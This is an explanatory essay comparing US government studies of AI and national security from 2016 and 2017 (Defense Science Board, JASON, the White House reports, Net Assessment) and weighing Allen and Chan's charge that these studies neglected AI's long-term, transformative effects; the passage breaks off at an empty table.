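# Government studies of AI and national security, and how far they considered long-term transformative effects

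## Who said that official studies neglected the long term, and what did they mean?

Between June 2016 and January 2017, the US government published five studies of artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks which normally require human intelligence. Three came from the White House and two from scientists and engineers who advise the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). A Pentagon office produced a sixth. Machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, had improved much faster than specialists expected, and officials wanted to know how it would affect weapons, research budgets and jobs.

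In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a July 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote that recent government studies were "generally concerned with the near-term future of AI". They made an exception for the study by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In their summary, they made the slightly different point that although the armed forces and intelligence agencies were planning to use more AI, "many of the most transformative applications of AI have not yet been addressed".

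Those are two complaints, one about how far ahead the studies looked and one about how large a change they considered. They are easy to confuse, but a study can have one fault without the other.

### The six studies

Allen and Chan's footnote lists six studies from four bodies and the White House staff. The earliest of the published ones is the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The board is a committee of outside experts that has advised the Pentagon on science and technology since the late 1950s (Zenko, *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*). By its own account, it has forty-eight appointed members, who serve for one to four years and work through task forces. Its group on autonomy included people from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and Lockheed. The board uses "autonomy" to mean delegating a decision to a machine within set limits, so that the machine chooses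 among courses of action instead of following a fixed rule. AI makes this possible, so the study was largely about AI.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) also came from outside advisers, a panel of scientists that studies technical questions for the government. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* called the panel "historically secretive", but this report was public and covered only unclassified basic research.

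Officials wrote the White House documents. The National Science and Technology Council is the main body through which a president's administration coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In October 2016 it issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The Executive Office of the President followed in December with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*.

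The exception is the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that Andrew Marshall ran from 1973 to 2015. Its job was to look far ahead through net assessments, which compare how rival states' military positions are developing over the long term. These assessments are meant to diagnose problems, while others choose the programmes.

| Study | Date | Sponsor | Type of body | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
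| *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board) | June 2016 | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Outside advisory committee | What stands in the way of wider military use of autonomy? |
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council) | October 2016 | White House | Council of officials | Where does AI stand, and what does it raise for society and public policy? |
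| *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council) | October 2016 | White House | Task force of officials | What AI research should the federal government pay for, especially where industry will not? |
| *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | December 2016 | White House | President's staff | How will automation by AI affect jobs and the economy? |
| *Perspectives on Research in AI and AGI* (JASON) | January 2017 | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Outside scientific panel | What lies behind the recent advances, do they lead towards general AI, and what basic research should the Pentagon support? |
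| Study of AI by the Office of Net Assessment | 2016 | Pentagon | Internal office | What could AI mean for defence in the longer term (on Allen and Chan's account)? |

Half of this list has little to do with defence. A report on automation and jobs was unlikely to examine the balance of military power, whatever period it covered. Allen seems to have objected to the neglect of military questions as much as to the short time horizon. According to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017), he said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that the White House had not yet addressed the military implications of AI at all.

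The charge is stronger against the Defense Science Board and JASON, because Pentagon officials sponsored both. The sponsors' instructions, or terms of reference, matter a good deal here. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, commissioned the board's autonomy study in a memo of 17 November 2014. The trade publication Inside Defense quoted him as writing that the technology was "rapidly advancing and finding widespread private sector and public sector application". He wanted the board to find the scientific, engineering and policy problems that the Pentagon had to solve before it could use autonomy more widely. Such a request naturally leads to a list of obstacles and a list of projects, and the board produced roughly that.

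JASON's sponsor did ask about general AI by name. In the statement of work, which JASON printed in an appendix, the sponsor wrote that the Pentagon needs machines that can cope with unstructured and uncertain surroundings, and that this requires a science of general machine intelligence. It then asked four questions. Had researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a machine to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way? Had they made enough progress on reasoning and planning in open, partly known settings? Did they understand human social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust and that could represent those users' goals? And could anyone verify that such systems would do what their makers wanted?

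All four questions are about the state of the science in 2016. None is about when general AI might arrive, or what would happen to the United States if a rival built it first. So the sponsor considered general AI but still commissioned a study of the present. A panel that answered those questions would produce a study that Allen and Chan could fairly call near-term, even if no one had decided that the long term was unimportant.

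### Advice and policy

These documents are advice to the US government, whose policy is set by officials with the authority to decide it. The front matter of the autonomy study says that its conclusions and recommendations do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position. The board's chairman, Craig Fields, endorsed every recommendation in his covering letter and urged the Pentagon to adopt them soon, but as an adviser he could do little more. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on the JASON study, told Motherboard that JASON's reports are "purely advisory" and "do not set policy".

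The White House documents are closer to policy. Serving officials wrote them, and the research plan sets objectives for all federally funded AI research, in government laboratories and in universities, though such a plan does not provide funding.

Advisory studies can still be influential. A 2016 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the Pentagon's own university, named the autonomy study as one of two informing defence leaders about the need for a new "offset", a technological advantage to counter rivals' growing strength. An omission from an influential advisory study is therefore worth noting, but it is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon as a whole had considered. JASON, for example, heard only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, and learned nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes. If classified analysis of the long term existed in 2017, neither JASON's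 report nor a footnote to published work would show it.

### Long-term and transformative

Allen and Chan put the boundary between the near and the long term at about five years. Counting from their publication date, the long term began in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five years is a short time for a military that keeps ships and aircraft in service for decades, but AI can change a lot in that time. The Defense Science Board stopped gathering information in August 2015, ten months before it published its study, so part of the period it treated as the near future had already passed by publication.

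The Belfer Center study set a high bar for how large a change must be to count as "transformative". Allen and Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology. They argued that each of these changed the strategy, organisation, priorities and resources of the US national security agencies, and they expected AI to do at least as much. Aircraft improved existing forces by giving armies a better way to see over a hill, but the transformative change was the creation of a separate US air force, with its own budget and its own theory of how to win wars. Software that helps a squadron schedule its repairs can save a lot of money, but that is a far smaller change than creating a new air force.

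Under these definitions, a large effect can come soon. One of Allen and Chan's examples is the delivery drone. They wrote that AI-enabled technology that could carry a package over a long distance was already commercially available, and that it might give weak states and armed groups a form of long-range precision strike. That capability once required an air force or a missile programme.

An effect can be a long way off and still be small, as a table by the Defense Science Board shows. The board sorted the abilities of autonomous systems into those available today, those likely in the near term and those that might come in the long term. The long-term abilities include "high-fidelity touch", which would help robots with work such as bomb disposal or engine repair but would not change military strategy. They also include "general purpose, idea-based reasoning", which might well change it.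 The board gave no dates for the three categories, so the two abilities look equally remote, and the table does not show which matters more.

### Narrow and general AI

All the studies of 2016 and 2017 also distinguish between narrow and general AI, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the other two. Narrow AI is built for particular tasks. In a digest of the White House report, the Robotics Law Journal (2016) gave game-playing, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples, and said that narrow AI already supported commercial services such as trip planning and targeted advertising. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

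Definitions of general AI were loose at the time, and JASON used more than one. In its summary, JASON wrote that AGI researchers seek to build machines that can perform "any task that a human might do". In the introduction, it added that general AI is "capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent", and it quoted a third definition from Wikipedia. The Federation of American Scientists, reporting on the study, treated the part about goals as central. But breadth of ability is different from having purposes of one's own. A system could do nearly everything that an office worker does at a screen and still pursue no aim beyond the one its user typed in, which would make it general by JASON's first definition but not by the second. Breadth is easier to test, and it is the property that matters for most questions about military and economic power.

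By Allen and Chan's argument, even people who doubted that general AI was coming had reason to consider the long term. It was common in these years to treat the two as the same subject, so that doubts about general AI could justify setting the long term aside. The Defense Science Board, for example, wrote in passing of "the long-term AI problem of general intelligence". But the military examples in Allen and Chan's summary are delivery drones, hacking operations that no longer need large skilled teams, and forged audio and video good enough to damage trust in institutions. None of these obviously requires a machine with a person's full range of abilities. Narrow AI could meet their standard for a transformative technology if enough of it came into wide use, and a study limited to narrow AI could still have covered the effects of that.

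### The sponsor

Allen and Chan wrote for Jason Matheny, who sponsored their study. He was then the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which Nextgov described as the research and development unit of the US intelligence community. Matheny had also co-chaired the task force behind the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, one of the documents they criticized.

This makes the charge more credible in one respect, since Allen and Chan understood what government studies are for and included their sponsor's own work in the criticism. But they also presented their study as helping to fill the gap they described. Their second recommendation was that the Pentagon should pay for "diverse, long-term-focused strategic analyses" of AI, and their fifth was more money for basic AI research at four agencies, including IARPA. Authors often identify gaps that their own studies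 address, and there is nothing improper in this. Still, the sentence about near-term studies was part of an argument for more long-term work, and they supported it with a footnote listing six titles.

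## What did the near-term studies examine, and what did they say about general AI?

Five of the six studies in that footnote are public, so readers can check the charge against them. The studies differed widely in how they treated general AI. The Defense Science Board (2016) barely mentioned it, JASON answered four questions about it, and White House officials estimated how far away it was.

### What stood in the way of autonomy

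In his memo commissioning the board's study, Frank Kendall asked which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously and when a human had to intervene. He wanted the board to concentrate on the technological and social limits to military use. The journalist Tucker (2014), who quoted Kendall's questions in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*, made the study sound more ambitious. He presented it as the military's attempt to learn whether to be afraid of AI, and thought the memo might "play a role in history".

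Between February and July 2015, the study group heard 25 briefers in six two-day sessions. More than half, including Kendall, came from the Pentagon or the armed forces, and others came from companies such as IBM, Northrop Grumman and Rolls-Royce. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015), the group was to meet in closed session for almost two weeks that August in Irvine, California. Seven months later, Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

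The board's main concern was trust in autonomous machines. An officer who deploys one has to know whether it is working within the limits of its competence, and someone has to be able to stop it when it is not. Software that learns makes this harder, because it changes with experience and the tests it passed before entering service become outdated.

Eleven of the board's twenty-six recommendations would change how the Pentagon tests, buys and oversees autonomous systems, trains people to work with them, and counters rivals' autonomous systems. The study's co-chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, thought these changes far more important and urgent than any single programme. Ten more describe example projects, such as unmanned submarines that clear sea mines and software that searches captured phones and disks for urgent intelligence.

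David and Nielsen wrote that they had decided not to recommend major new programmes, given the state of the budget. The recommended projects offered useful savings, but their effects would have been much smaller than those of creating an air force. One project would have given the Navy better software for planning supplies, at $10 million over two years. Another would have built a robotic warehouse that the Army could move, at $30 million over three years. The board had learned that a commercial operator moved such a warehouse in 48 hours, while similar operations took infantry units 144 hours.

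The board also concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted that this was hard to quantify. It reasoned that companies were improving the technology quickly for their own markets, and that rivals could buy the results as easily as the United States could. The board used this conclusion to argue for adopting existing technology faster, rather than to make a claim about the long term.

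### How far ahead the board looked

The board's undated table of projected capabilities covers sensing, reasoning, physical action and teamwork. It lists natural language processing and reasoning informed by culture and values as likely in the near term, and scene understanding, empathy and judgement among the abilities that might come in the long term. The table indicates which abilities the board thought difficult, but it does not describe what a military with the listed capabilities would look like.

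The board's final group of recommendations, five "stretch problems", is more revealing because it includes durations and costs. Most are prize competitions modelled on the races that had helped start the self-driving car industry. The board defined a stretch problem as a goal that is "hard-but-not-too-hard" and wanted each to rely largely on existing technology.

| Stretch problem | Aim | Estimated time and cost |
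|---|---|---|
| Social movements | Trace the causes of unrest abroad and show leaders where events might lead | Four years, about $75 million |
| Swarms | Attack or defend with hundreds or thousands of cheap, simple machines | Annual games, about $25 million a year |
| Internet-connected devices | Detect large intrusions by watching network traffic | Five years, $80 million |
| Military vehicles | Keep autonomous vehicles working through a cyberattack | Six years, $60 million |
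| Air operations | Produce a new plan of attack within an hour of developing the targets | $25 million a year until achieved |

The longest fixed term is six years. Counted from June 2016, it ends in June 2022, almost exactly where Allen and Chan would divide the near term from the long term.

For its proposal on social movements, the board wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, to build a digital "scale model of society" filled with data on recent events. Competitors would write programs to find the causes of those events. The organisers would hold back the data on one episode, such as the conflict in Ukraine and Crimea, and give each program only the earlier data. A program would qualify if the actual outcome was among the likely outcomes it generated. In later rounds, on events still under way, judges would reward the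 programs that produced the fullest range of possible futures, with clear explanations of the reasoning behind them.

The board recognized that nobody can reliably forecast a rare event from past correlations, and that listing the possible paths and their causes is more useful than a single prediction. The same reasoning applies to AI, the technology the board was studying, but it did not propose a similar exercise for AI.

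Its discussion of swarms comes closest to describing a transformative effect. It suggested that large numbers of small aircraft with crude aim could shut down a forward refuelling point by scattering small explosives across it and exhausting the defenders' ammunition. The best defence might be another swarm. If that is right, a military that has invested in a few expensive aircraft and ships has a serious problem, and it might have to change what it buys and how it organises its forces. But the board was discussing tactics here, and it recommended a yearly game to explore them.

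The study came close to discussing strategy once more, in a list of difficult questions that the group had "grappled with". The group asked whether the United States could be "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives" if autonomous systems saved the lives of American personnel and bystanders. This question concerns when a country goes to war, and answering it well might have taken a separate study, but none of the twenty-six recommendations addresses it.

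General AI received less attention. The board wrote that nobody needed to solve general intelligence to build valuable systems for limited purposes. This was sound engineering advice and reasonable guidance for an acquisition chief deciding what to buy, but it does not address what would follow if somebody did solve the problem.

### Why neural networks are hard to trust

JASON had a narrower brief than the board and examined the technology in much more depth. Seven of the seventeen talks it heard over three days in June and July 2016 had general or human-level AI in their titles, including "Prospects for General Intelligence" by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist.

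Much of its report is a tutorial on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances. A deep neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by adjustable numbers called weights, w, and adds them up together with a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through a non-linear function, commonly max(0, z), which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without this step, any number of layers could do no more than a single linear layer.

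At the start the weights are random and the network's answers are useless. To train it, engineers show it an example with a known answer y, compare that with the network's output a, and calculate an error, such as E = ½(y − a)². They then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The back-propagation algorithm calculates these rates layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Engineers repeat the process over many thousands or millions of examples, until the average error stops falling.

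Researchers had all of this by the 1980s, but according to JASON, they lacked large sets of labelled examples and chips fast enough to use them, and results came quickly once both were available. Google's speech group, for instance, cut its error rate on single words from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015.

The same process explains JASON's main worry, that people had very little intuition about how these networks would fail. JASON called the shapes that the networks try to fit "almost unknowably intricate". Nobody writes down the rule by which a trained network recognises a tank. The rule is spread over millions of weights, and an engineer cannot read through them as she might read a conventional program. Instead, she has the network's average error on examples kept back from training. That is enough for tagging holiday photographs, but the examples for a weapon may not resemble the battlefield,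 and an average treats a harmless mistake like a disastrous one.

The JASON panel called the missing qualities the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and several more. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted the panel's bluntest passage on this. In it, the panel doubted that engineers could apply their usual validation methods to deep learning at all, and called this a "potential roadblock" to military use. JASON recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into a proper branch of engineering. This finding may depend less on how far ahead one looks than any other in the five studies, because a network that nobody can validate is a larger problem if it is more powerful.

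JASON sometimes looked beyond five years. It expected autonomous military ground vehicles to need at least a decade of difficult work. It also forecast that each new generation of chips would do only about 20% more calculations per unit of energy, compared with 180% in earlier decades, so most further gains would have to come from better chip designs and more efficient networks. It found that a growing share of leading research was possible only for large organisations with huge data sets and many fast processors, so it concluded that the Pentagon should provide shared data and computers for its researchers. It did not consider which countries would have such organisations, as this was outside its instructions.

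### JASON's case against planning for general AI

JASON's sponsor asked it four yes-or-no questions about general AI. On general ways of acquiring knowledge, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no". It said that progress was enormous but came one domain at a time. On planning in open settings, it pointed to self-driving cars, though it did not think their progress came from any element of general intelligence. It gave an unqualified no on systems that users would trust, but it saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals. It called methods of verifying AI "immature".

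The panel concluded from this that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI to match the one in deep learning. It advised the Pentagon to keep spending on general AI "modest" and thought research on AI that assists people was much more promising.

JASON had three main reasons for its view of general AI. The first was the record of progress by domain. The second was the judgement of the AI100 panel, a group of prominent researchers convened at Stanford, who had just reported that no machine had lasting goals of its own and that none was likely to in the near future. The panel was considering the period up to 2030, so the view JASON adopted looked fairly far ahead. The third reason was military need. Pentagon officials hoped that AI would give the United States a new advantage over its rivals, and JASON found that no element of their strategy depended on progress in general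 AI.

The second reason depends on how "autonomy" is defined. JASON complained that the word has two meanings: freedom of will, and the much more ordinary ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated inputs, as in "automatic". It placed existing weapons in the second category, including a South Korean sentry robot that demands a password and can shoot anyone who fails to give it. JASON wrote that such machines were "not even a small step" towards general AI. The Defense Science Board used a different definition, under which a drone that plans its own route is autonomous, though JASON's definition would place it closer to automatic.

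JASON was right that the public confused general AI with other AI. But it defined general AI as having independent goals, which made general AI seem further away than a definition based on breadth of ability would have.

One of the JASON panel's formal findings was that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and general AI. In 1997, for example, the *New York Times* wrote that a computer able to beat a champion at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016 using a neural network, a massive search and a great deal of practice. JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition in that success, or in the success of computers at chess.

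JASON took that history to mean that impressive feats are poor evidence of general intelligence. But the history also shows that methods that look narrow keep succeeding at tasks that seemed to need general intelligence. General AI might therefore come from the methods that were already advancing fastest, without a revolution in the research field of that name. JASON assessed general AI largely by the state of that field, which it described as having little funding and few researchers.

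JASON gave an example of how this might happen. It showed a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the player's bag. No machine in 2016 could answer or discuss this question, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so plausibly, given data on a wide enough range of human activity. The panel knew that there was no clear line between recognising objects and understanding a situation, yet its advice still treated general AI as a separate line of development.

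The studies gave even less space to what general AI would do to national security. JASON wrote that the importance of AI to the Pentagon, and of general AI if it were to advance significantly, was "so self-evident that it needs little elucidation here". It may have been self-evident that general AI would matter, but Allen and Chan wanted someone to work out how it would matter, to whom and how quickly.

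Press coverage made the finding sound more sweeping than it was. ITPro's article *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* is typical, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote that sentient machines might always remain fiction. JASON did report, with apparent approval, that most computer scientists found talk of existential threats "at best uninformed", but its own finding concerned the signs present in 2016.

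### The White House's twenty years

White House officials looked further ahead than either defence panel. The subcommittee behind *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* began work in May 2016 and had members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Its parent body, the National Science and Technology Council, published the report that October. By then the White House had co-hosted five public workshops, one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for information.

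In their covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years (before 2036). They expected machines to overtake people on more and more individual tasks in the meantime. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, quoted a similar forecast from the body of the report, that general AI was at least decades away. Officials defined general AI by its breadth and did not mention independent goals, so their forecast and JASON's finding concern slightly different things.

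They also argued that policy in the near to medium term should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. They thought the government should work on the safety and security problems that AI already posed while paying for some research on more advanced systems. People who worried about general AI were pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit devoted to the subject, had sent in a submission, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) described the result as "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". MIRI was used to being ignored, however, so it may have been easy to please.

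As a safeguard in case the forecast was wrong, officials instructed the subcommittee to keep watching AI in government, in industry and abroad, and to look for "important technology milestones". They wanted early warning of changes in other countries that might require a change in American policy. It is sensible to handle a distant and uncertain event by leaving policy alone for now, deciding which signs would count against the forecast, and checking for them regularly. But this approach depends on continued monitoring, and the administration that set up the subcommittee had about three months left in office.

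The White House report covers military matters briefly, though more fully than Greg Allen's remarks in Nextgov suggested. It has a section of about two pages on AI in weapons and a shorter one on cybersecurity. In their summary, officials suggested that automating the work of security experts could protect many more systems at much lower cost, and they discussed autonomous weapons mostly in terms of precision, law and ethics. Allen's point was fair but overstated, since the White House had addressed the conduct of autonomous weapons but not how AI would affect American power.

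The two companion documents are long-term in a different sense. The first strategy in the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* is to make long-term investments in AI research, meaning investments in work that pays off too slowly or too uncertainly for companies to fund. The plan comes closest to discussing long-term consequences in a short passage on a research topic, how to keep AI safe if it becomes able to rewrite its own software.

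*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which followed in December, examined the consequences of AI for workers. It gave estimates that automation threatened between 9% and 47% of American jobs over the next decade or two. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but officials still found it worth publishing and planning around. The president's economic advisers expected low-paid workers to suffer most and thought the wage gap between more and less educated people might grow. They wanted the government to retrain workers and make sure the gains were widely shared. No one in the White House had commissioned a comparable study for defence that looked ten or twenty years ahead and drew policy conclusions despite deep uncertainty.

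### Never asked, or considered and set aside

A study can leave out the long term because nobody asked about it, or because its authors considered it and decided that it did not matter yet. Only the first is neglect in the plain sense. A considered judgement may prove badly wrong, but others can at least check the reasons given for it.

Nobody asked the Defense Science Board to consider long-term effects. The parts of Kendall's memo that journalists quoted are about obstacles to using autonomy, and the board described its task the same way. Its one sentence on general intelligence is too brief to count as a judgement on the long term. If this was neglect, the sponsor bears most of the responsibility, although the board could have done more with its own question about foreign policy. The research plan belongs in the same group, because its purpose was to decide what to fund, which gave little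 reason to ask what would follow if the research succeeded.

JASON and the October report from the National Science and Technology Council both considered general AI before setting it aside, so it would be unfair to say they neglected it. JASON heard seven talks on the subject. In the October report, White House officials gave a forecast, an argument about policy and a plan to watch for signs that they were wrong. The December report is hard to describe as either neglecting general AI or setting it aside. It looked well beyond five years, but on a subject unrelated to national security.

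But JASON and the White House set aside only the arrival of general AI. Neither had a reason to dismiss the large effects that narrow AI might have on military power, because neither discussed those effects at length and no sponsor had asked them to. Allen and Chan's complaint is strongest on this point, since their own examples needed only narrow AI.

### A study that was not on the list

Allen and Chan could have chosen six studies that suited their argument. One way to check is to look at a comparable study they left out. CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, published *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski 2017) in January 2017, the same month as JASON's study. In more than 300 pages, it examined the state of AI and robotics and what they might mean for autonomous weapons.

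He began by claiming that the military was close to a revolution in which unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons would conduct warfare. He then listed ten advances from 2016, beginning with AlphaGo's victory, which most experts had expected to take another 15 to 20 years. From these he concluded that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable", even to the people who build it. He also described a move by AlphaGo so strange that its opponent, Lee Sedol, left the room for fifteen minutes to recover.

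Ilachinski used "unpredictability" to describe both how the technology would develop and how a given machine would behave. He thought that no one could predict the technology's development, but that one could still anticipate many of the difficulties the Pentagon would face. The rest of his summary covers those difficulties, and much of it would have been familiar to the Defense Science Board. A 2012 Pentagon directive required testers to analyse unexpected behaviour by autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt, but Ilachinski found that existing tests could not do this. An autonomous system has too many possible states to examine them all, its behaviour depends on surroundings that also vary without limit, and testers have to recertify it repeatedly if it learns.

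A shorter version, CNA (2017), names several gaps, including too little appreciation of this unpredictability, the lack of an agreed framework for autonomy, and a disconnect between the people who design autonomous systems and those who work out how to use them. A sequel, *Artificial Intelligence* (Ilachinski 2020), describes the original as a study of the conceptual, technical and operational challenges facing the Pentagon.

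The CNA study mostly supports Allen and Chan's description. Ilachinski took the possibility of transformative change more seriously than the board had, but he devoted his summary to obstacles the Pentagon already faced. One extra study cannot prove that Allen and Chan's list was representative, but it makes it less likely that they picked only the most short-sighted examples.

A five-year boundary looks odd for defence, because Ilachinski also reported that the Pentagon took an average of 91 months to get from its first formal comparison of the options for a new system to having that system ready for use. At that pace, a programme that started in the month he published would have delivered its first working equipment in August 2024, two years into what Allen and Chan called the long term.

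## What did the studies that looked further ahead do differently?

The Office of Net Assessment's summer study of AI, chaired by the engineer Matthew Daniels, dates from July 2016, a month after the Defense Science Board published its report on autonomy. Its title is about what questions the Pentagon should be asking, which is an unusual starting point for an official study. Frank Kendall had told the board to look for obstacles, and JASON's sponsor had supplied four questions, but Daniels's group seems to have treated finding the right questions as its job.

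It is hard to be surer than that, because the study is not public. Outsiders have its title, its date, its chairman's name and a few references by people who knew the work. They do not know its findings, how far ahead the group looked, or whether anyone at the Pentagon acted on its advice. The office does much of its work out of public view. In connection with litigation, the Pentagon released the covers of some other studies written for the office, but these reveal very little about the studies' arguments. The Department of Defense's *ONA Cover Sheets* gives, for example, the title, author and contract number of a 2013 report on air-to-air combat.

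Readers therefore have to trust Allen and Chan's judgment in making the summer study an exception. The best public evidence of how Daniels thought about the subject is a paper he published five years later.

### Changes in what makes a country powerful

Meanwhile, Daniels had gained unusual influence over military AI. According to the Department of War's *Matthew Daniels*, he advised the Director of Net Assessment and then became the Pentagon's first technical director for machine learning and AI, overseeing its research in the field. He then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. CSET noted that its founding director was Jason Matheny, for whom Allen and Chan had written their study.

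At Georgetown, Daniels wrote *National Power After AI* (2021) with Ben Chang. They acknowledged that their work had "benefitted directly" from the 2016 summer study. They did not identify which ideas came from it, so the paper can't replace the missing report, but it does show how the same line of thought developed.

Daniels and Chang thought that AI would change which assets make a country powerful and what its government tries to achieve, as well as improve what the country already has. They objected to the common approach of asking only how much AI will improve existing assets, "making aircraft, businesses, and nations, say, 10 percent faster and stronger". That approach treats competition in AI as a simple race won by the country that adopts the most AI soonest. A planner who followed it would be preparing for a form of competition that may have changed by the time it starts.

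The studies compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialization, the number of soldiers a state could raise was a fair guide to its military power. Afterwards, analysts also had to count its factories and the resources that supplied them. The change took decades, and the studies treated it as revolutionary because of its eventual size, not its speed. They divided such changes into new sources of power, changes in the importance of old ones, and changes in governments' aims.

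| Type of change | Example from history | What Daniels and Chang expected of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New source of power | The combustion engine made access to oil vital | Computing power, data, skilled AI researchers, and organisations able to use them |
| Old source gains or loses importance | Ballistic missiles made distance a weaker defence | Population size matters less, and productive scientists matter more |
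| Governments' aims change | Industry offered a way to grow rich without conquering territory | Authoritarian rule and information warfare become more tempting |

Their argument about computing power is the most concrete. They reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold by 2018. The United States and its allies held most of what a manufacturer needs to make the most advanced AI chips. If armies come to rely on autonomous machines, defence planners might count a country's supply of chips as they once counted its men of military age. This would help rich countries with ageing populations, including both the United States and China.

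They reasoned that a tool that makes researchers more productive is worth most to a country that already has many good researchers. Their example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. Railways had similarly favoured countries with access to steel. AI might therefore widen existing gaps between countries as well as let small countries catch up.

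The argument about aims is the most original and the least certain. Daniels and Chang cited research on the records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which found that more than 1.5% of the population worked or informed for it. Software that watches cameras, bank accounts and social media could do much of that work with far fewer people. If dictatorship becomes cheaper to run and does less damage to the economy, more governments may choose it. They also suggested that China might decide its best chance of absorbing Taiwan was AI-written propaganda, though they described the more advanced kinds of information warfare as speculative.

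All of this could happen without general AI, if machines take over more and more mental work the way engines took over physical work. Daniels and Chang also started their analysis from the country instead of the machines, which were the Defense Science Board's starting point. One result is that they differed from JASON, which thought the flaws of neural networks might keep them out of military use. Daniels and Chang agreed that the flaws were serious, but they expected governments and companies to use the systems anyway for the next two or three decades because they were so valuable, just as people had adopted insecure information technology in the 1990s.

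The paper's weakness is that it would be very hard to prove wrong. It contains almost no dates or probabilities, and many of its claims are about what "may" happen over decades. Daniels and Chang called it "a starting place for broader thinking", which is fair. A planner can use it to decide what to watch, such as chips and the movement of scientists, but it is of little help in deciding how much to spend on either.

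### How Allen and Chan built their argument

Allen and Chan, writing four years earlier, wanted to advise specific agencies on specific decisions. They began with how AI might affect a country's military, information and economic superiority, and for each they described changes far larger than any in the official studies.

The military possibilities they described included surveillance good enough to end guerrilla warfare, and small robots that would make assassination common and hard to trace. They expected AI to help intelligence agencies collect and analyse far more data, but also to make it much easier for others to lie to those agencies. They looked furthest ahead in their economic argument, which cited a prediction by Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, that a third of American men between 25 and 54 might be out of work by the middle of the century. They compared this with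 the "resource curse", in which a government that lives on oil revenue has little need for its citizens' work or taxes and so has less reason to treat them well. A state that lived on the output of machines might also have less reason to treat its citizens well.

They also expected population to matter less to national power, so a small country with a lead in AI could become much stronger than its size would suggest. Daniels and Chang later made the same point. These writers were not working independently, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. Allen and Chan knew the 2016 summer study, and Daniels and Chang thanked Allen for commenting on their drafts.

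Allen and Chan next examined four earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, aerospace, computer networks and their use in cyber operations, and biotechnology. They compared each one's destructive potential, cost, complexity, and usefulness to civilians, and how hard it is to spy on or monitor other countries' work on it. These features largely determine how much control a government can have over a technology. Nuclear weapons are immensely destructive but otherwise fairly easy to manage. Bomb material has to be made in large, expensive plants that satellites can photograph, and few private companies have any use for it.

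Allen and Chan thought AI might turn out to be destructive, cheap, simple to copy, commercially valuable and easy to hide, the combination that would make a technology hardest to manage. Anyone who steals a program can copy it for nothing. Software that finds faces in photographs can also find targets, and aerial photographs of an office don't show what its programmers are writing.

This conclusion is plausible for many uses of AI but weaker for the most advanced systems. Because of the rise in computing that Daniels and Chang described, building such a system takes a very large number of chips, and a small group of countries controls the means of making them. A government therefore has more control over who can build the best AI than the worst case implies, though it has much less control over who uses a leaked copy.

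Allen and Chan also graded how well the US government had managed each of the four technologies. The aims they used were to keep the country's technological lead, support peaceful uses and limit the risk of catastrophe, and they applied the same aims to AI. They drew five lessons from the four histories.

| Lesson | Support from history | Related recommendation for AI |
|---|---|---|
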